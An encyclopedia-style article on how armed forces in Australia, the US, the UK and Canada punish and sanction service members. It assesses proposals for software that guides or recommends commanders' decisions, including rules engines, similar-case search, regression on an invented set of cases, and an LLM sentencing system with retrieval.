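# Automated Decision Support in Military Justice and Administrative Sanctions

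## How commanders punish and sanction service members

Military justice is the law and policy that armed forces use to discipline their own members. Lawyers and judges run only a small part of it. Commanders, the officers in charge of units, punish most minor offences and start many of the career measures that follow misconduct, usually without legal training. Automated decision support is software that helps with those decisions, for example by finding the rule that applies, showing what other commanders did in similar cases, or recommending an outcome. Its appeal is consistency, since two commanders can reach different results on the same facts. How much it could help depends on what commanders decide, which rules they follow, and who corrects their mistakes.

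Armed forces can deal with misconduct in three ways, and some cases involve more than one. In summary discipline, a commander or other officer punishes a minor offence without a court. A court-martial is a military criminal court, with lawyers and a judge or panel. An administrative sanction is an official career measure that the force takes outside the disciplinary process, such as a formal warning, censure, reduction in rank or discharge.

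Choosing which route a case takes is itself a judgment. In *Discipline as a Tool to Achieve Readiness*, Combe, a US Marine lawyer who commanded an embassy security region from 2024 to 2026, describes making this choice by asking up to three questions. The first was whether the Marine could still do useful service in the current post. If not, Combe asked whether the Marine could do so elsewhere in the Corps and, if that was also impossible, how to free the position for someone else. The answers pointed towards counselling, removal from the post, punishment or discharge. Two officers who disagree at this stage will send the same case into procedures with different penalties and rights, before either has considered how severe a punishment should be.

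### Summary discipline

Australia's rules come from the Defence Force Discipline Act 1982. The Parliament of Australia's *Defence Legislation Amendment (Discipline Reform) Act 2021* (2021) rewrote them for minor cases from December 2022. The lowest tier is an infringement scheme for members up to the rank of Army captain or its equivalent. An infringement officer gives the member a notice, and the member may choose to go before a discipline officer. That choice counts as an admission only for the purposes of the scheme, and the member appears without a representative. The discipline officer can punish the member, leave a trivial infringement unpunished, dismiss the matter if the member had a reasonable excuse, or decline to deal with it because it is too serious. A member who chooses not to go before a discipline officer may be charged instead.

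Charges for minor offences go to a summary authority, which is either the commanding officer or a more senior officer appointed by the defence chiefs (a superior summary authority). More senior authorities can impose heavier penalties, and penalties also vary with the offender's rank.

| Decision-maker | Whom they can punish | Heaviest penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline officer | Captain and below, minor infringements only | Fine of one day's pay; three days' extra duties or stopped leave |
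| Senior discipline officer | Captain and below, all infringements | Fine of three days' pay; seven days' extra duties, stopped leave or restricted privileges |
| Commanding officer | Captain and below | Private: detention for 7 days, or 28 as an "elective" punishment. Sergeant: loss of one rank, also elective |
| Superior summary authority | Major-general and below | As above; for senior officers, loss of seniority or a fine of 14 days' pay |
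| Defence Force magistrate or restricted court-martial | Any member | Dismissal; six months' imprisonment |
| General court-martial | Any member | Dismissal; imprisonment, for life where the offence allows it |

On active service the detention limits for a private are 14 and 42 days. For the disciplinary offences that the Act lists, a summary authority may impose an elective punishment only after giving the member the chance to choose trial by a court-martial or a Defence Force magistrate, a military lawyer who sits alone. (The most senior officers have no elective tier.)

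The trial is a simplified form of criminal trial. The Judge Advocate General's *Explanatory Statement, Summary Authority Rules 2019* (2019) describes lay officers prosecuting, defending and deciding the case. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, as the federal Criminal Code requires. The accused may stay silent, and hearsay cannot prove a fact. A lawyer may represent the accused only if the officer hearing the case agrees. That officer may take advice on practice and procedure with both sides present, and must give reasons for the punishment.

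Every summary conviction goes to a reviewing authority, who must first obtain a legal officer's report and must follow its opinion on questions of law. The *Defence Force Discipline Act 1982* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1982) also allows the member to petition for a review. The reviewing authority can quash the conviction, order a new trial or revisit the punishment. The member cannot appeal from a summary authority to a court-martial.

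Summary hearings in Australia fell from 1,392 in 2014 to 189 in 2023, according to the Judge Advocate General's *Report for the period 1 January to 31 December 2024* (Rush, 2025). Part of the fall occurred because the 2021 Act abolished a junior tier of summary authorities that had heard 925 of the 2014 cases. But hearings before commanding officers also fell, from 449 to 175. The report has no summary figures for 2024 because a new case-management system failed to produce them. The small number of recent hearings and the gap in the data would make it harder to build a decision-support tool from recent cases.

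The American equivalent, nonjudicial punishment under Article 15 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the federal statute on military offences, is less like a trial. In *Is Military Justice Sentencing on the March?*, Baker (2014), then chief judge of the highest US military appeals court, likens the commander to prosecutor, jury and judge in one, but stresses that the process is administrative and produces no criminal conviction. Penalties include reprimand, loss of pay, restriction to certain places, extra duties and reduction in grade. Under the statute, an officer ranked major or above can take half of an enlisted member's pay for two months and impose 60 days' restriction.

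A service member's main protection is the right to refuse Article 15 punishment and demand a court-martial, which risks a conviction and a heavier sentence. This right is unavailable in limited circumstances, notably aboard ship. A member who accepts Article 15 can appeal to the next superior officer if they consider the punishment unjust or disproportionate, and a military lawyer must review the appeal if the penalty passes certain thresholds. The Army has traditionally required proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the Navy and Marine Corps have required only that guilt be more likely than not, so the same evidence could justify punishment in one service but not in another.

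Commanders impose nonjudicial punishment under Article 15 far more often than cases go to court-martial. Baker reports that the Army had 42,407 nonjudicial punishments in 2013 and 1,467 courts-martial of all kinds, a ratio of about 29 to one. The counts are old, but they show that a decision aid would be used mostly for nonjudicial punishment. According to Combe, the punishment stays in a Marine's record for the rest of the Marine's career and is likely to affect promotion and selection for special duties. A commander can suspend part of the penalty, ordinarily for six months, and the suspended part lapses if the member stays out of trouble during that time.

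In Britain, under the *Armed Forces Act 2006*, the Defence Council or an officer it appoints may review a summary finding or punishment at any time. According to UK government guidance, one purpose of these reviews is a common approach to findings and punishments across the services. A reviewing officer can also refer a case to the Summary Appeal Court. Human reviewers in Britain therefore already do part of the job that advocates of software have in mind for it. Canada has moved towards less formality. In June 2022 it created "service infractions", non-criminal breaches that officers deal with at summary hearings. The Government of Canada's *Military Justice System Statistics* record 518 such hearings in 2024/25.

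### Courts-martial

Serious charges go to tribunals that are far more like civilian criminal courts. In Australia, a general court-martial has a president and at least four other members, and a restricted one has a president and at least two. A judge advocate, who must have been a lawyer for at least five years, guides them on the law. The Director of Military Prosecutions decides whether a case goes to a court-martial or a magistrate, and most go to a magistrate. Legal review follows conviction here too, and a convicted member can appeal to the separate Defence Force Discipline Appeal Tribunal.

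An Australian court-martial panel gives no reasons for its verdict or sentence, as a magistrate would, which matters to anyone comparing sentences. Rush calls panel sentencing anachronistic and notes that Australia is alone among its closest intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) in still having panels decide both guilt and penalty. A government bill introduced in 2026 would move sentencing to the judge advocate and require reasons. It would also set up a new scheme for minor contraventions. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 61, 2025-26* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the earliest start date for the bill's changes to summary discipline, so the summary rules above apply throughout 2026.

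The United States has three kinds of court-martial. A summary court-martial can impose at most one month's confinement. Special and general courts-martial handle what civilians would call felonies. They have a military judge and counsel on both sides, and they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. For offences committed since late December 2023, the judge decides the sentence in all but capital cases. For many of these offences, the judge sentences within set ranges called sentencing parameters. Appeals go first to the service's own court of military judges, then to the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, which has five civilian judges, and potentially to the Supreme Court.

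Commanders have lost some of their authority to punish service members. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Report on the State of Military Justice for Fiscal Year 2025*, special trial counsel (specialist military prosecutors) held exclusive court-martial authority that year over certain offences, including homicide, sexual offences and domestic abuse. Commanders keep the fullest control over minor punishment and administrative action.

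### Administrative sanctions

Administrative action applies more widely than discipline because it does not require an offence. *Adverse administrative action*, the Australian term, responds to conduct or performance below the standard the force expects. It can be a formal warning, a censure, a reduction in rank or termination of service. The decision-maker usually begins by sending the member a notice to show cause, which sets out the proposed sanction and the reasons for it, and invites a reply. The decision-maker then considers the reply and decides, usually on the balance of probabilities.

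The Australian Defence Force often ends someone's service on the ground that keeping them is "not in the interests of the Defence Force". *iCan Help You*, an Australian Army Research Centre article that proposes software for these decisions, lists factors the phrase covers, including performance, behaviour, suitability for a role or rank, workforce planning, morale, and the force's reputation. Two conscientious officers could understand these factors correctly and still weigh them differently.

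Administrative sanctions can have worse consequences for a service member than a punishment. An Australian commanding officer who convicts a private of a minor offence outside active service can impose at most 28 days' detention and cannot dismiss the private. Only a magistrate or a court-martial can impose dismissal as a punishment, after a trial with lawyers, rules of evidence and the criminal standard of proof. Administrative termination can end the same career after only a notice and a chance to reply.

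The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force's *Inquiry into the Weaponisation of the Military Justice System* (2026) concluded that the disciplinary process is more transparent and has stronger safeguards than the administrative one. Support officers for members who receive a notice to show cause mostly pass messages to the chain of command. Lawyers routinely review termination decisions before they become final, but no rule requires this. The force can also terminate a member's service after a tribunal has considered dismissal and decided against it, which members see as double jeopardy. The Inspector-General recommended mandatory legal review, an advocate of the member's choosing, and a bar on termination based solely on facts that a tribunal has already dealt with. The Inspector-General also recommended stopping commanding officers from initiating terminations on the "interests"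 ground, partly because some could use the threat as leverage.

The inquiry drew on 362 submissions, case reports, roundtables and focus groups. This evidence can show where safeguards are weak, but not what share of administrative decisions are wrong. Among the findings most relevant to software is that integrated instruction in discipline, administrative action and complaint handling has declined, along with skills and confidence. The Inspector-General proposed compulsory training before promotion at every level. A decision aid would either compete with this training or, preferably, support it.

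American commanders have a similar range of administrative measures: written counselling, a letter of reprimand, relief for cause (removal from a post) and separation from the service. A reprimand can be a punishment under Article 15 or a purely administrative letter, and a member who receives the administrative letter cannot demand a court-martial instead. The right to refuse Article 15 therefore protects members less than it first appears to. When a Marine refuses Article 15 punishment, Combe advises the commander to consider whether relief or separation would be enough.

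A separation board has several members, and an authority outside the unit generally makes the final decision, so separation depends less on one person's judgment than Article 15 punishment does. Under Defense Department rules, however, an enlisted member is ordinarily entitled to a board only after six years' service or if the discharge could be "other than honorable", which can disqualify a veteran from benefits. Others respond in writing. Boards decide on the balance of probabilities. A former U.S. service member can apply to a discharge review board or a board for correction of military records. In Australia, a serving member can lodge a redress of grievance, a formal complaint against the decision.

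### Where software could enter

*iCan Help You* distinguishes three functions that software can have in an official decision. It can decide, so that the outcome takes effect without a person's judgment. It can recommend an outcome, which an officer may accept or reject. Or it can guide the officer through the relevant facts, law and policy and leave the outcome open. Only software that recommends or guides is a decision aid in the strict sense, because a person still decides. How far the law lets an officer rely on it is a separate question. In practice, guidance can shade into recommendation, for example when a screen that lists every available sanction puts "reduction in rank" at the top in bold type.

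Consistency means treating like cases alike and different cases differently. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on cases that deserve the same treatment, as when one commander reprimands a soldier for missing a watch and another fines a soldier a week's pay in an identical case. Bias is error in one direction, either across a whole system, as when every commander is too harsh, or against one group. A tool could remove noise without reducing bias by making every commander equally harsh on the same people.

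Uniformity is not enough either. In one of Combe's hypothetical cases, a corporal or sergeant abandons overnight barracks duty and falsifies the logbook. She is a single mother whose childcare fell through, and she admits everything. Combe thinks severe punishment would be wrong, though in a database her case would look like any other abandoned post. The Australian Department of Defence (2026), summarising the Inspector-General's findings, warned that applying military justice processes "rigidly, ineptly or blindly" can be an unintentional abuse of them.

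A rules engine, one of three kinds of software that come up in this field, applies written rules as explicit if-then steps. Under the Australian infringement scheme, for example, a discipline officer can deal with an absence without leave of up to three hours, and a senior discipline officer with one of up to 24 hours. If a commander enters "five hours", the program returns "senior discipline officer" and the relevant provision. Anyone can trace the answer, but someone must first write the rule down, and if-then steps can't settle whether an excuse is reasonable.

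A trained model starts from past cases instead. In supervised learning, developers give the model old files with known outcomes and adjust it until it predicts those outcomes well. It might then estimate that officers usually fined a private with this record two days' pay for a five-hour absence. That estimate reflects past practice, including any noise and bias in it. A large language model is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise files and draft documents. It could read the statements about the missing soldier, pick out the claimed excuse and draft the infringement notice. It handles untidy material that a rules engine could not process, but it can also produce a fluent account that misstates the file or the rule, and an officer without legal training may not notice.

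## The proposal to guide commanders with software

Captain Samuel White, who has served in the Australian Army as an infantry officer and a lawyer, has described how software might help commanders with these decisions. *iCan Help You*, his paper in the *Australian Army Journal*, begins with the workload of administration, which takes commanders away from training for combat. Military lawyers can advise them, but officers without legal training still have to find their way through the policy. The public version of the *Military Personnel Policy Manual*, one of the main rulebooks, was 745 pages long when White wrote. In an Army unit, administrative sanctions are often overseen by the adjutant, a senior captain with less experience of military justice than the commanders who impose them.

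White gives no figures on how often commanders get the policy wrong, so the size of the problem is an assumption. The policy's complexity is easier to confirm. IGADF's *Discipline Auditor Checklist* (2026), which the Inspector-General's auditors use to inspect units, takes 70 pages to cover 15 topics, from the forms that appoint a discipline officer to alcohol testing. IGADF's *Administrative Auditor Checklist* (2026) is another 78 pages.

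White proposes software to help officers set punishments, impose administrative sanctions and plan careers. Only punishments and sanctions belong to military justice, and they need different software, although White calls all of it machine learning.

### Help with punishment

White thinks machine learning suits decisions about punishment because the facts are mostly settled by that stage and the officer has relatively few factors to weigh. The Defence Force Discipline Act requires the officer to consider civilian sentencing principles and the need to maintain service discipline. White's list covers the offender's rank, age and maturity, physical and mental condition, personal history, previous convictions, relationship with any victim, and behaviour before, during and after the offence. It also includes the further effects of a conviction or punishment on the offender. White would add time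 in rank, qualifications and dependants, and take financial circumstances from the pre-sentence report.

The list is short, but some of the entries are hard to supply. A personnel database holds a private's age and rank, but someone has to judge the private's "maturity" before the software can use it. Two officers who would have disagreed about the punishment might instead disagree about whether to enter "immature", so the noise would remain, but at an earlier step.

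White points to Form C2 as a source of data. The force introduced this digital record of summary trials in 2020 under new procedural rules. It lists the charge, personal details, conviction, punishment and the officer's reasons. The reasons could be the most useful, because they may explain why similar charges drew different punishments. But the form covers only summary trials, so it leaves out cases that officers handled by infringement notice or administrative action. White accepts that the military dataset is small and suggests adding civilian cases. Civilian courts do not consider service discipline, however, so their cases cannot show how much weight to give it.

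White's paper recommends a force-wide "risk assessment algorithm" to make punishment more consistent, and cites American courts that use such tools. A larger problem is that a risk assessment estimates how likely someone is to offend again, which is not the same as the punishment they deserve. Suppose a private with a clean record punches another soldier, and a second private, who is often late back from leave, is late again. The second private may well be more likely to reoffend, but the punch is the more serious wrong. Two commanders could also receive the same accurate score and still punish differently, because the score does not specify how to convert risk into a fine or days of detention. Software that recommended punishments would need a different model, trained on past sentences.

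White's account of how to check a model also needs correcting. A yes-or-no model gives a false positive when it reports a feature that is absent, and a false negative when it misses one that is present. White defines a false positive as "incorrect identification of a correct input" and a false negative as incorrect identification of an incorrect one. If a "correct input" means a case that has the feature, White has swapped the two definitions.

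For a tool that flags members who meet the conditions for a termination notice, a false positive in the standard sense puts someone's career at risk by mistake, while a false negative misses a qualifying case. White's definitions swap these terms, so an official who used them to set error limits could set the stricter limit on the wrong error. Neither term fits the size of a punishment very well. If officers usually fine a private two days' pay and the tool recommends three, a tester needs to measure the difference.

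Published results from courts-martial and magistrates' trials showed twice as many charges and convictions for junior soldiers as for non-commissioned officers (corporals, sergeants and similar ranks). White warns that a carelessly built model trained on these results could lead to harsher punishment for junior soldiers. White also recognises that the figures cannot show whether junior soldiers offend more often or whether their superiors charge them more readily.

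### The alcohol policy as a rules engine

For administrative sanctions, White wants software that guides the officer. The officer would enter the conduct, and a decision tree would lead to the right policy. The screen would show how much discretion the officer has, when the member must have a chance to respond, which deadlines apply and which considerations are relevant. This design calls for a rules engine rather than a model trained on what other commanders usually did, because an officer dealing with a soldier's second drinking incident, for example, needs to know what the policy requires.

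White's example is the Army's alcohol policy, which sets out escalating responses. The first two columns below give the policy as White reports it, and the last shows how a rules engine could carry it out.

| Incident | Instruction to the commanding officer | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| First | "May" issue a notice to show cause for a formal warning | Show both options, notice or no notice, with neither preselected |
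| Second | "Should" issue a notice for a formal warning or a reduction in rank | Recommend a notice and ask which sanction to propose; let the officer decline and record why |
| Third | "Are to" issue a notice for termination | Tell the officer that a notice is required, help to draft it, and refer any doubt to a lawyer |

The software needs several pieces of information before it can choose a row. One is the member's service. An Air Force procedure from 2018, in the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence FOI 781/23/24* (2024), cites a separate Air Force annex on alcohol, so the Army's rules would be wrong for an aviator. Next, the software prompts the officer to state whether an alcohol-related incident occurred and what evidence supports that, since only the officer can answer.

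The program then determines how many earlier incidents count. It can search the member's record, but the officer should confirm the result because the record may be incomplete. IGADF auditors compare the incidents on file with the number the unit reported. White's summary does not specify when an old incident stops counting, and it does not cover a fourth incident. A developer would have to find those rules in the policy. If the policy does not contain them, the program should stop and refer the case to a lawyer.

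A later order banned drinking on warlike operations and exercises abroad, as Forces News reported in *Booze ban for Australian military during 'warlike operations' and exercises abroad*. According to LADbible, a member who fails a random test on these deployments "will have administrative action commenced against them". A commander who can choose whether to act on a first incident at home can therefore be required to act on one overseas.

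White calls all three of the Army's instructions "non-discretionary", but by the paper's own account only the last one is. The difference matters for commanders as well as for the people they sanction, because a service member who breaches a mandatory provision may face administrative or disciplinary action. In its main body of instructions, the Australian Department of Defence (2022) marks these provisions with "must" and "must not". "Are to" also reads as an order, but developers should ask the officials who own the policy to confirm this, and the screen should show the original wording. Human auditors already make this distinction. IGADF prints mandatory requirements in bold, and a unit that misses one must take corrective action, while the other items lead at most to suggestions.

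If a programmer coded "may" as "must", every soldier with a first incident would receive a notice, including those whose commander would have chosen a quiet talk. The resulting sanction can have lasting effects. In 2016 the Navy told an officer that a formal warning would stay permanently on his record and that he should not expect promotion for 12 months, in a notice quoted by the Defence Force Discipline Appeal Tribunal in *McCleave v Chief of Navy* (2019). The opposite mistake, coding "are to" as advice, would let one commander start termination after a third incident while another did nothing, which is the inconsistency the software was meant to remove.

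A required notice is also different from a required termination, as White points out. The manual's current termination rules, which Defence released with the Australian Defence Force's *Interim Directive on Consideration of Suspension from Duty and Involuntary Separation* (2024), give a member at least 14 days to reply. Unless the Chief of the Defence Force issues the notice, one person must issue it and a different person must decide. The software should therefore treat the notice and the decision as separate tasks for separate officers, and it should not preselect "termination" for the second officer.

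This account relies on White's description of the alcohol policy, in a paper whose latest references date from 2021. Anyone who builds or uses such a tool would have to check the current policy and know which document prevails when two conflict. For example, the *Military Personnel Policy Manual* and legislation override the Air Force's personnel instructions, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence FOI 687/23/24* (2024). Each rule in the program needs a date and a place in that order of precedence, and someone has to update it whenever the policy changes.

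The same kind of software could apply other countries' rules, but it would need different questions. The Canadian Armed Forces' *DAOD 5019-7, Alcohol Misconduct* tells commanding officers dealing with repeated misconduct that they "should" ask a central career office whether to start the release process. Under a stricter US Army rule, reproduced by an advice service called the GI Rights Hotline, commanders must start separation proceedings if a soldier has another alcohol or drug incident within 12 months of successfully completing treatment. An American version of the software would therefore need a question about when the soldier completed treatment.

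### Triggers for ending a career

White concedes that the test of whether keeping a member is "in the interests of the Defence Force" would be harder to turn into software. White proposes a list of "triggers", types of conduct that would settle the question or nearly settle it. Some triggers would "absolutely" justify termination, including sexual criminal convictions, substantiated complaints of domestic violence, and driving while heavily intoxicated. For theft, fraud, other breaches of trust, and drug possession by Air Force members, the software would strongly recommend termination.

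White's lists have changed. An earlier version, written with Lincoln Sudholz for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, made drug possession an "absolute" trigger and put domestic violence in a lower, "strict" tier. The later paper moves both without explaining why. It also proposes amending the Defence Regulation so that convictions for dishonesty, such as fraud, or lack of control, such as assault, would automatically count as being against the force's interests. But the paper's own lists include fraud only as conduct for which termination is strongly recommended, and they don't include assault. Software would apply any of these versions consistently, but the choice of version would determine whether some people kept their careers.

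Official policy has left more room for judgment. The Australian Department of Defence's *MILPERSMAN Part 9* (2023), part of the same personnel manual, said that commanders "may" issue a termination notice for physical violence at home under certain conditions, for example if a civil court had found that the member committed it. The Australian Defence Force's 2024 directive went further to make decisions more consistent. It covers charges with a maximum penalty of at least two years' imprisonment, and other serious misconduct such as domestic violence and sexual harassment. Once a disciplinary, criminal or administrative process has substantiated serious misconduct, the responsible officer "must consider" issuing a notice.

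The officer must then weigh the effects on the member, complainants and witnesses, any mental health condition, and the force's capability, discipline and public standing. The officer must give written reasons even for a decision to take no action. Software applying this rule would open a file that the officer could not close without giving reasons, whereas software applying White's absolute trigger would enter the decision itself.

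A duty to consider termination addresses a plausible source of noise, since some commanders may raise the possibility while others never do. Automatic triggers would go further and make outcomes more predictable. White argues that this would improve retention, because members want to know which conduct will end their service and resent seeing serious misconduct punished lightly. The paper offers no retention data to support this.

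The case against automatic triggers is stronger. A shove in a queue and a beating could both lead to a conviction for assault, and the trigger would treat them alike. A retired special forces officer objected similarly to the overseas alcohol ban, telling a radio station that it "generalises some individual issues", LADbible reported. Automatic triggers would also move some discretion earlier, since the outcome would largely depend on someone's decision about whether a complaint was substantiated or whether to charge a scuffle as an assault.

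Termination would remain discretionary under White's amendment. The regulation allows, but does not require, the Chief of the Defence Force to end a member's service if keeping the member is not in the force's interests. After a trigger had settled the question of interests, an officer would still have to decide whether to use the power. Software that displayed "interests test: failed" could easily hide that choice. It could also make it easier for commanding officers to start terminations on this ground, although the Inspector-General has recommended that they stop doing so.

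### The McCleave case

White uses a hypothetical drawn from the McCleave case to illustrate the benefit of triggers and more consistent rules. Lieutenant Justin McCleave, a lawyer in the Navy Reserve, claimed pay for three days of training in June 2015 that he had not done. In White's account, commanders chose administrative action over discipline and gave him a formal warning, although a reasonable person could have concluded that a dishonest legal officer should leave the force.

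The Defence Force Discipline Appeal Tribunal's judgment gives a more complicated history. McCleave received counselling and finished the training in August 2015. He denied intending to defraud and cited his wife's serious illness and pressure at work. In November 2016 the second-in-command of his base, HMAS Cerberus, sent him a notice proposing a censure. Her successor decided on a formal warning, but the Navy never issued it. The Director of Military Prosecutions, who is independent of commanders, then charged him. In March 2018 McCleave pleaded guilty to making a false statement recklessly, the alternative to a charge of making it knowingly, and received a severe reprimand.

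White's triggers would have been little help in deciding this case. The proposed amendment requires a conviction, and McCleave had none when his commanders chose administrative action. The software would have recommended termination if his conduct counted as fraud or a breach of trust, but an officer would first have had to decide whether claiming early for training that McCleave later completed was fraud. Even his eventual conviction, for recklessness, might not show the "lack of honesty" that the amendment also requires.

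The appeal arose from a failure of coordination. McCleave's lawyer had asked whether McCleave would face charges, because a frank reply to the notice would give up his right to silence. The second-in-command answered that she would not take disciplinary action. Two of the three judges held that she had spoken only for her own command, and dismissed the appeal. Justice Logan, the tribunal's president, dissented. He considered the later prosecution an abuse of process and suggested that the case might reveal "a systemic disjunct" between administrative action and prosecution. White also cites a speech in which Logan (2018) discussed whether discharging members administratively, instead of prosecuting them, supports or subverts military justice. Triggers would make that question more pressing because they would steer more cases towards termination without trial.

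A simple rules engine could have helped with the coordination problem without judging what McCleave deserved. Before an officer issued a notice about conduct that might also be an offence, the program could prompt the officer to check whether the Director of Military Prosecutions had decided to prosecute. If the member wanted an assurance, the program could display a message that the Act gives the Director the power to rule out prosecution, and that a commander's promise may not bind the Director.

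### Assisting without deciding

*iCan Help You* concludes that machine learning is not ready to make decisions for the force but could "very readily" assist by recommending or guiding. Part of the reason is that Defence policy makes a person answerable for each decision, and a member may struggle to challenge a decision if nobody can follow how the software reached its result. White expects the force to need new policy on accountability and review, and perhaps legislation.

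White also suggests that officers are less likely to rely on software blindly if it is used only to assist them. The paper cites no evidence for this, and the claim is doubtful because an officer who is short of time can accept a recommendation without checking it. If the software's guidance sets out the rule and leaves the outcome open, the officer has less to copy but may still not notice that the software has applied the wrong rule.

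White says that any such system must be tested, but the paper describes no prototype and does not compare commanders' decisions with and without software. Its only performance figures come from a Veterans' Affairs system that helps staff assess compensation claims. Researchers could run a fairly simple first trial of the alcohol guide. They could give officers written cases with agreed answers under the policy, let half the officers use the guide, and count the missed notices, unnecessary notices and wrong deadlines in each group. This would show whether the guide helped officers follow the policy, though not whether the policy was fair.

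Published reaction to the idea has been brief and friendly. Defence Connect, an Australian trade publication, summarised the paper without questioning its method. A reader who commented on the earlier version on The Cove, about five years after it appeared, agreed that frequent policy changes are hard to keep up with. The reader thought software would save a great deal of time just by gathering the documents relevant to a case.

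## How a tool would recommend a sentence from past cases

White's alcohol guide could work as a rules engine because the policy already states what a commander may or must do after each incident. No such rule sets how many days' pay a private should lose for a five-hour absence. Software that recommends a figure has to derive it from past cases, and there are three main ways to do this. A sentencing information system finds similar cases and shows what officers did in them. A supervised model calculates the usual sentence from the features of the case. A large language model reads the file, searches for policy and precedents, and drafts a recommendation with reasons.

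A small set of invented cases shows how much the recommended sentence depends on the developer's choices. Each row describes a private who was absent without leave. The fines do not follow any armed force's real scale.

| Case | Hours absent | Earlier offence | Missed guard duty | Fine (days' pay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | No | No | 1 |
| B | 5 | No | No | 1 |
| C | 4 | Yes | No | 2 |
| D | 9 | Yes | No | 4 |
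| E | 5 | No | Yes | 3 |
| F | 10 | No | Yes | 5 |
| G | 6 | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| H | 12 | Yes | Yes | 10 |

A commander now has to punish another private, who was absent for five hours, has an earlier offence and missed a guard duty.

### Showing the spread of similar cases

A sentencing information system takes the facts of the new case and a definition of "similar", then finds the past cases that meet the definition. It displays the middle sentence from those cases (the median), along with the lowest and highest. The system doesn't recommend a sentence, but a busy officer may treat the median as a recommendation.

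| Definition of "similar" | Matching cases | Median fine | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence within two hours of the new one | A, B, C, E, G | 2 | 1–6 |
| Any absence | All eight | 3.5 | 1–10 |
| Earlier offence | C, D, G, H | 5 | 2–10 |
| Missed guard duty | E, F, G, H | 5.5 | 3–10 |
| Earlier offence and missed guard duty | G, H | 8 | 6–10 |

All five medians are correct, yet the highest is four times the lowest. Narrower definitions produce closer matches but fewer of them. The last row has only two cases, so its range reflects only two officers' opinions. If the program also required a similar length of absence, only case G would remain.

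Such a tool therefore typically fails because it defines similarity poorly. The database may also lack the fact that matters most, such as the failed childcare in Combe's example. Letting officers adjust the definition helps with unusual cases, but it also lets them keep searching until the median matches a decision they have already made. A well-designed system would show the number of matches and the original officers' reasons, and would record each search.

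### Predicting the usual sentence

Supervised learning replaces the search with a formula. Developers describe each past case by its features, such as the length of the absence, and label it with the outcome they want to predict. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, explain that designers usually choose the features and the possible labels, while an algorithm works out how to predict the label from the features.

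Suppose the developer uses two features, an earlier offence and a missed guard duty, with the fine as the label. The algorithm needs a starting fine and an amount to add for each feature. It chooses the numbers that keep the total of the squared differences between predicted and actual fines as small as possible. For the eight cases, the result is:

Predicted fine = 0.5 days + 3 days for an earlier offence + 4 days for a missed guard duty

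The new case has both features, so the model outputs a fine of 7.5 days' pay. If the developer adds the length of the absence as a third feature, the output falls to about 5.5 days, because the privates with the heaviest fines were also away longer. Choosing features has much the same effect as defining similarity, but the officer sees a single number and may not realise that anyone made a choice. The three-feature formula also predicts a fine slightly below zero for case A. The developer has to add the legal limits separately because the formula doesn't include them.

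When there are few past cases, a single one can noticeably change the prediction. In case H, one officer decided to take ten days' pay. Without that case, the two-feature formula would give 6 days for the new case instead of 7.5. Australia has held few summary hearings recently, even counting all offences and ranks, so a model of absences by privates would have very few cases to learn from.

Developers normally test a model on cases kept out of its training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* with 82,138 Chinese criminal judgments, using 80% for training. The models had to predict which of ten ranges, such as six to nine months, each prison term fell into. The best conventional model was right 42% of the time, and a much simpler method based on word counts did almost as well. On a second collection of judgments,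 both were right only about a third of the time.

A near miss counts as a failure in these scores, and some of the error may come from inconsistency among the judges. In the invented set, cases G and H have the same two features but different fines, so a model that uses only those features cannot match both. If the two officers disagreed for no good reason, a model would have to reproduce that arbitrary difference to predict both fines correctly.

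A perfect score would show only that the model predicts what officers usually do. Suppose commanders routinely gave one day of extra duties to soldiers who humiliated recruits. A model trained on those cases would recommend one day of extra duties, and testers would find it accurate. Justifying that punishment would require a separate argument about what such conduct deserves.

Copying the usual decision can still improve on individual decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, discusses work by Kleinberg and colleagues on releasing defendants before trial. A model trained to predict the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges, probably because the judges gave too much weight to striking details. The researchers could show this improvement because they had a separate measure of success, the defendants' later conduct. Armed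 forces have no comparable record of the punishment each soldier deserved.

A risk assessment uses later conduct as its label, such as whether a private offended again within a year, so its score cannot determine what fine the private deserves. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that someone also has to set the cut-off for "high risk", and that moving it reduces one type of error while increasing the other. The punishment also affects the label. A soldier in detention has little chance to be late for duty, and a discharged soldier disappears from the disciplinary records, so the label doesn't show how either would have behaved without the punishment.

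### Drafting a recommendation with reasons

A language model can start from the case file instead of a row in a table, but it also needs a searchable library of policy and past decisions. The program finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. The model then generates a recommended punishment and the reasons for it.

Chen and colleagues built such a system. The model lists the facts that should affect the sentence and writes a search request when it needs a rule. The program then searches one of four collections: statutes, legal books, past judgments or official sentencing guidelines. By default, the program returns the three best matches, and the model continues until it reaches a sentence.

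One of their examples shows why the choice of document matters. A man named Deng had cheated a timber buyer out of 50,000 yuan. National law sets three to ten years' imprisonment for fraud involving a "huge" amount, but Hunan province's guidelines set the threshold. The system found those guidelines, which count 50,000 yuan as "huge". After accounting for Deng's confession and the victim's forgiveness, it recommended three years, the same sentence the court gave. An earlier system cited the national law but missed the Hunan threshold, and recommended one to two years.

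A military system could make the same mistake by retrieving another service's policy or an outdated version, and the draft would still read well. Written reasons give an officer more to check than a number alone, but plausible reasons do not prove that the model used them to reach its figure.

The training method shows that this design depends on past sentences too. Chen and colleagues gave the model a reward for each attempt:

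Reward = 0.8 × (1 if the sentence falls in the same range as the court's, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (a score from 0 to 1 for the factors listed)

A second language model supplied the score for the factors. Most of the reward came from matching the court's sentence. The researchers tried several versions of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and measured how often each chose the correct range.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Main test set | Second test set |
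|---|---|---|
| Prompted to reason, no search | 21% | 23% |
| Search added, no further training | 28% | 29% |
| Trained on past sentences, no search | 42% | 38% |
| Trained with rewards and search | 46% | 44% |

Search alone helped less than training on past sentences, and combining the two worked best. Current models could exceed these figures. A much larger model in the same family scored 38% and 37% with neither search nor extra training.

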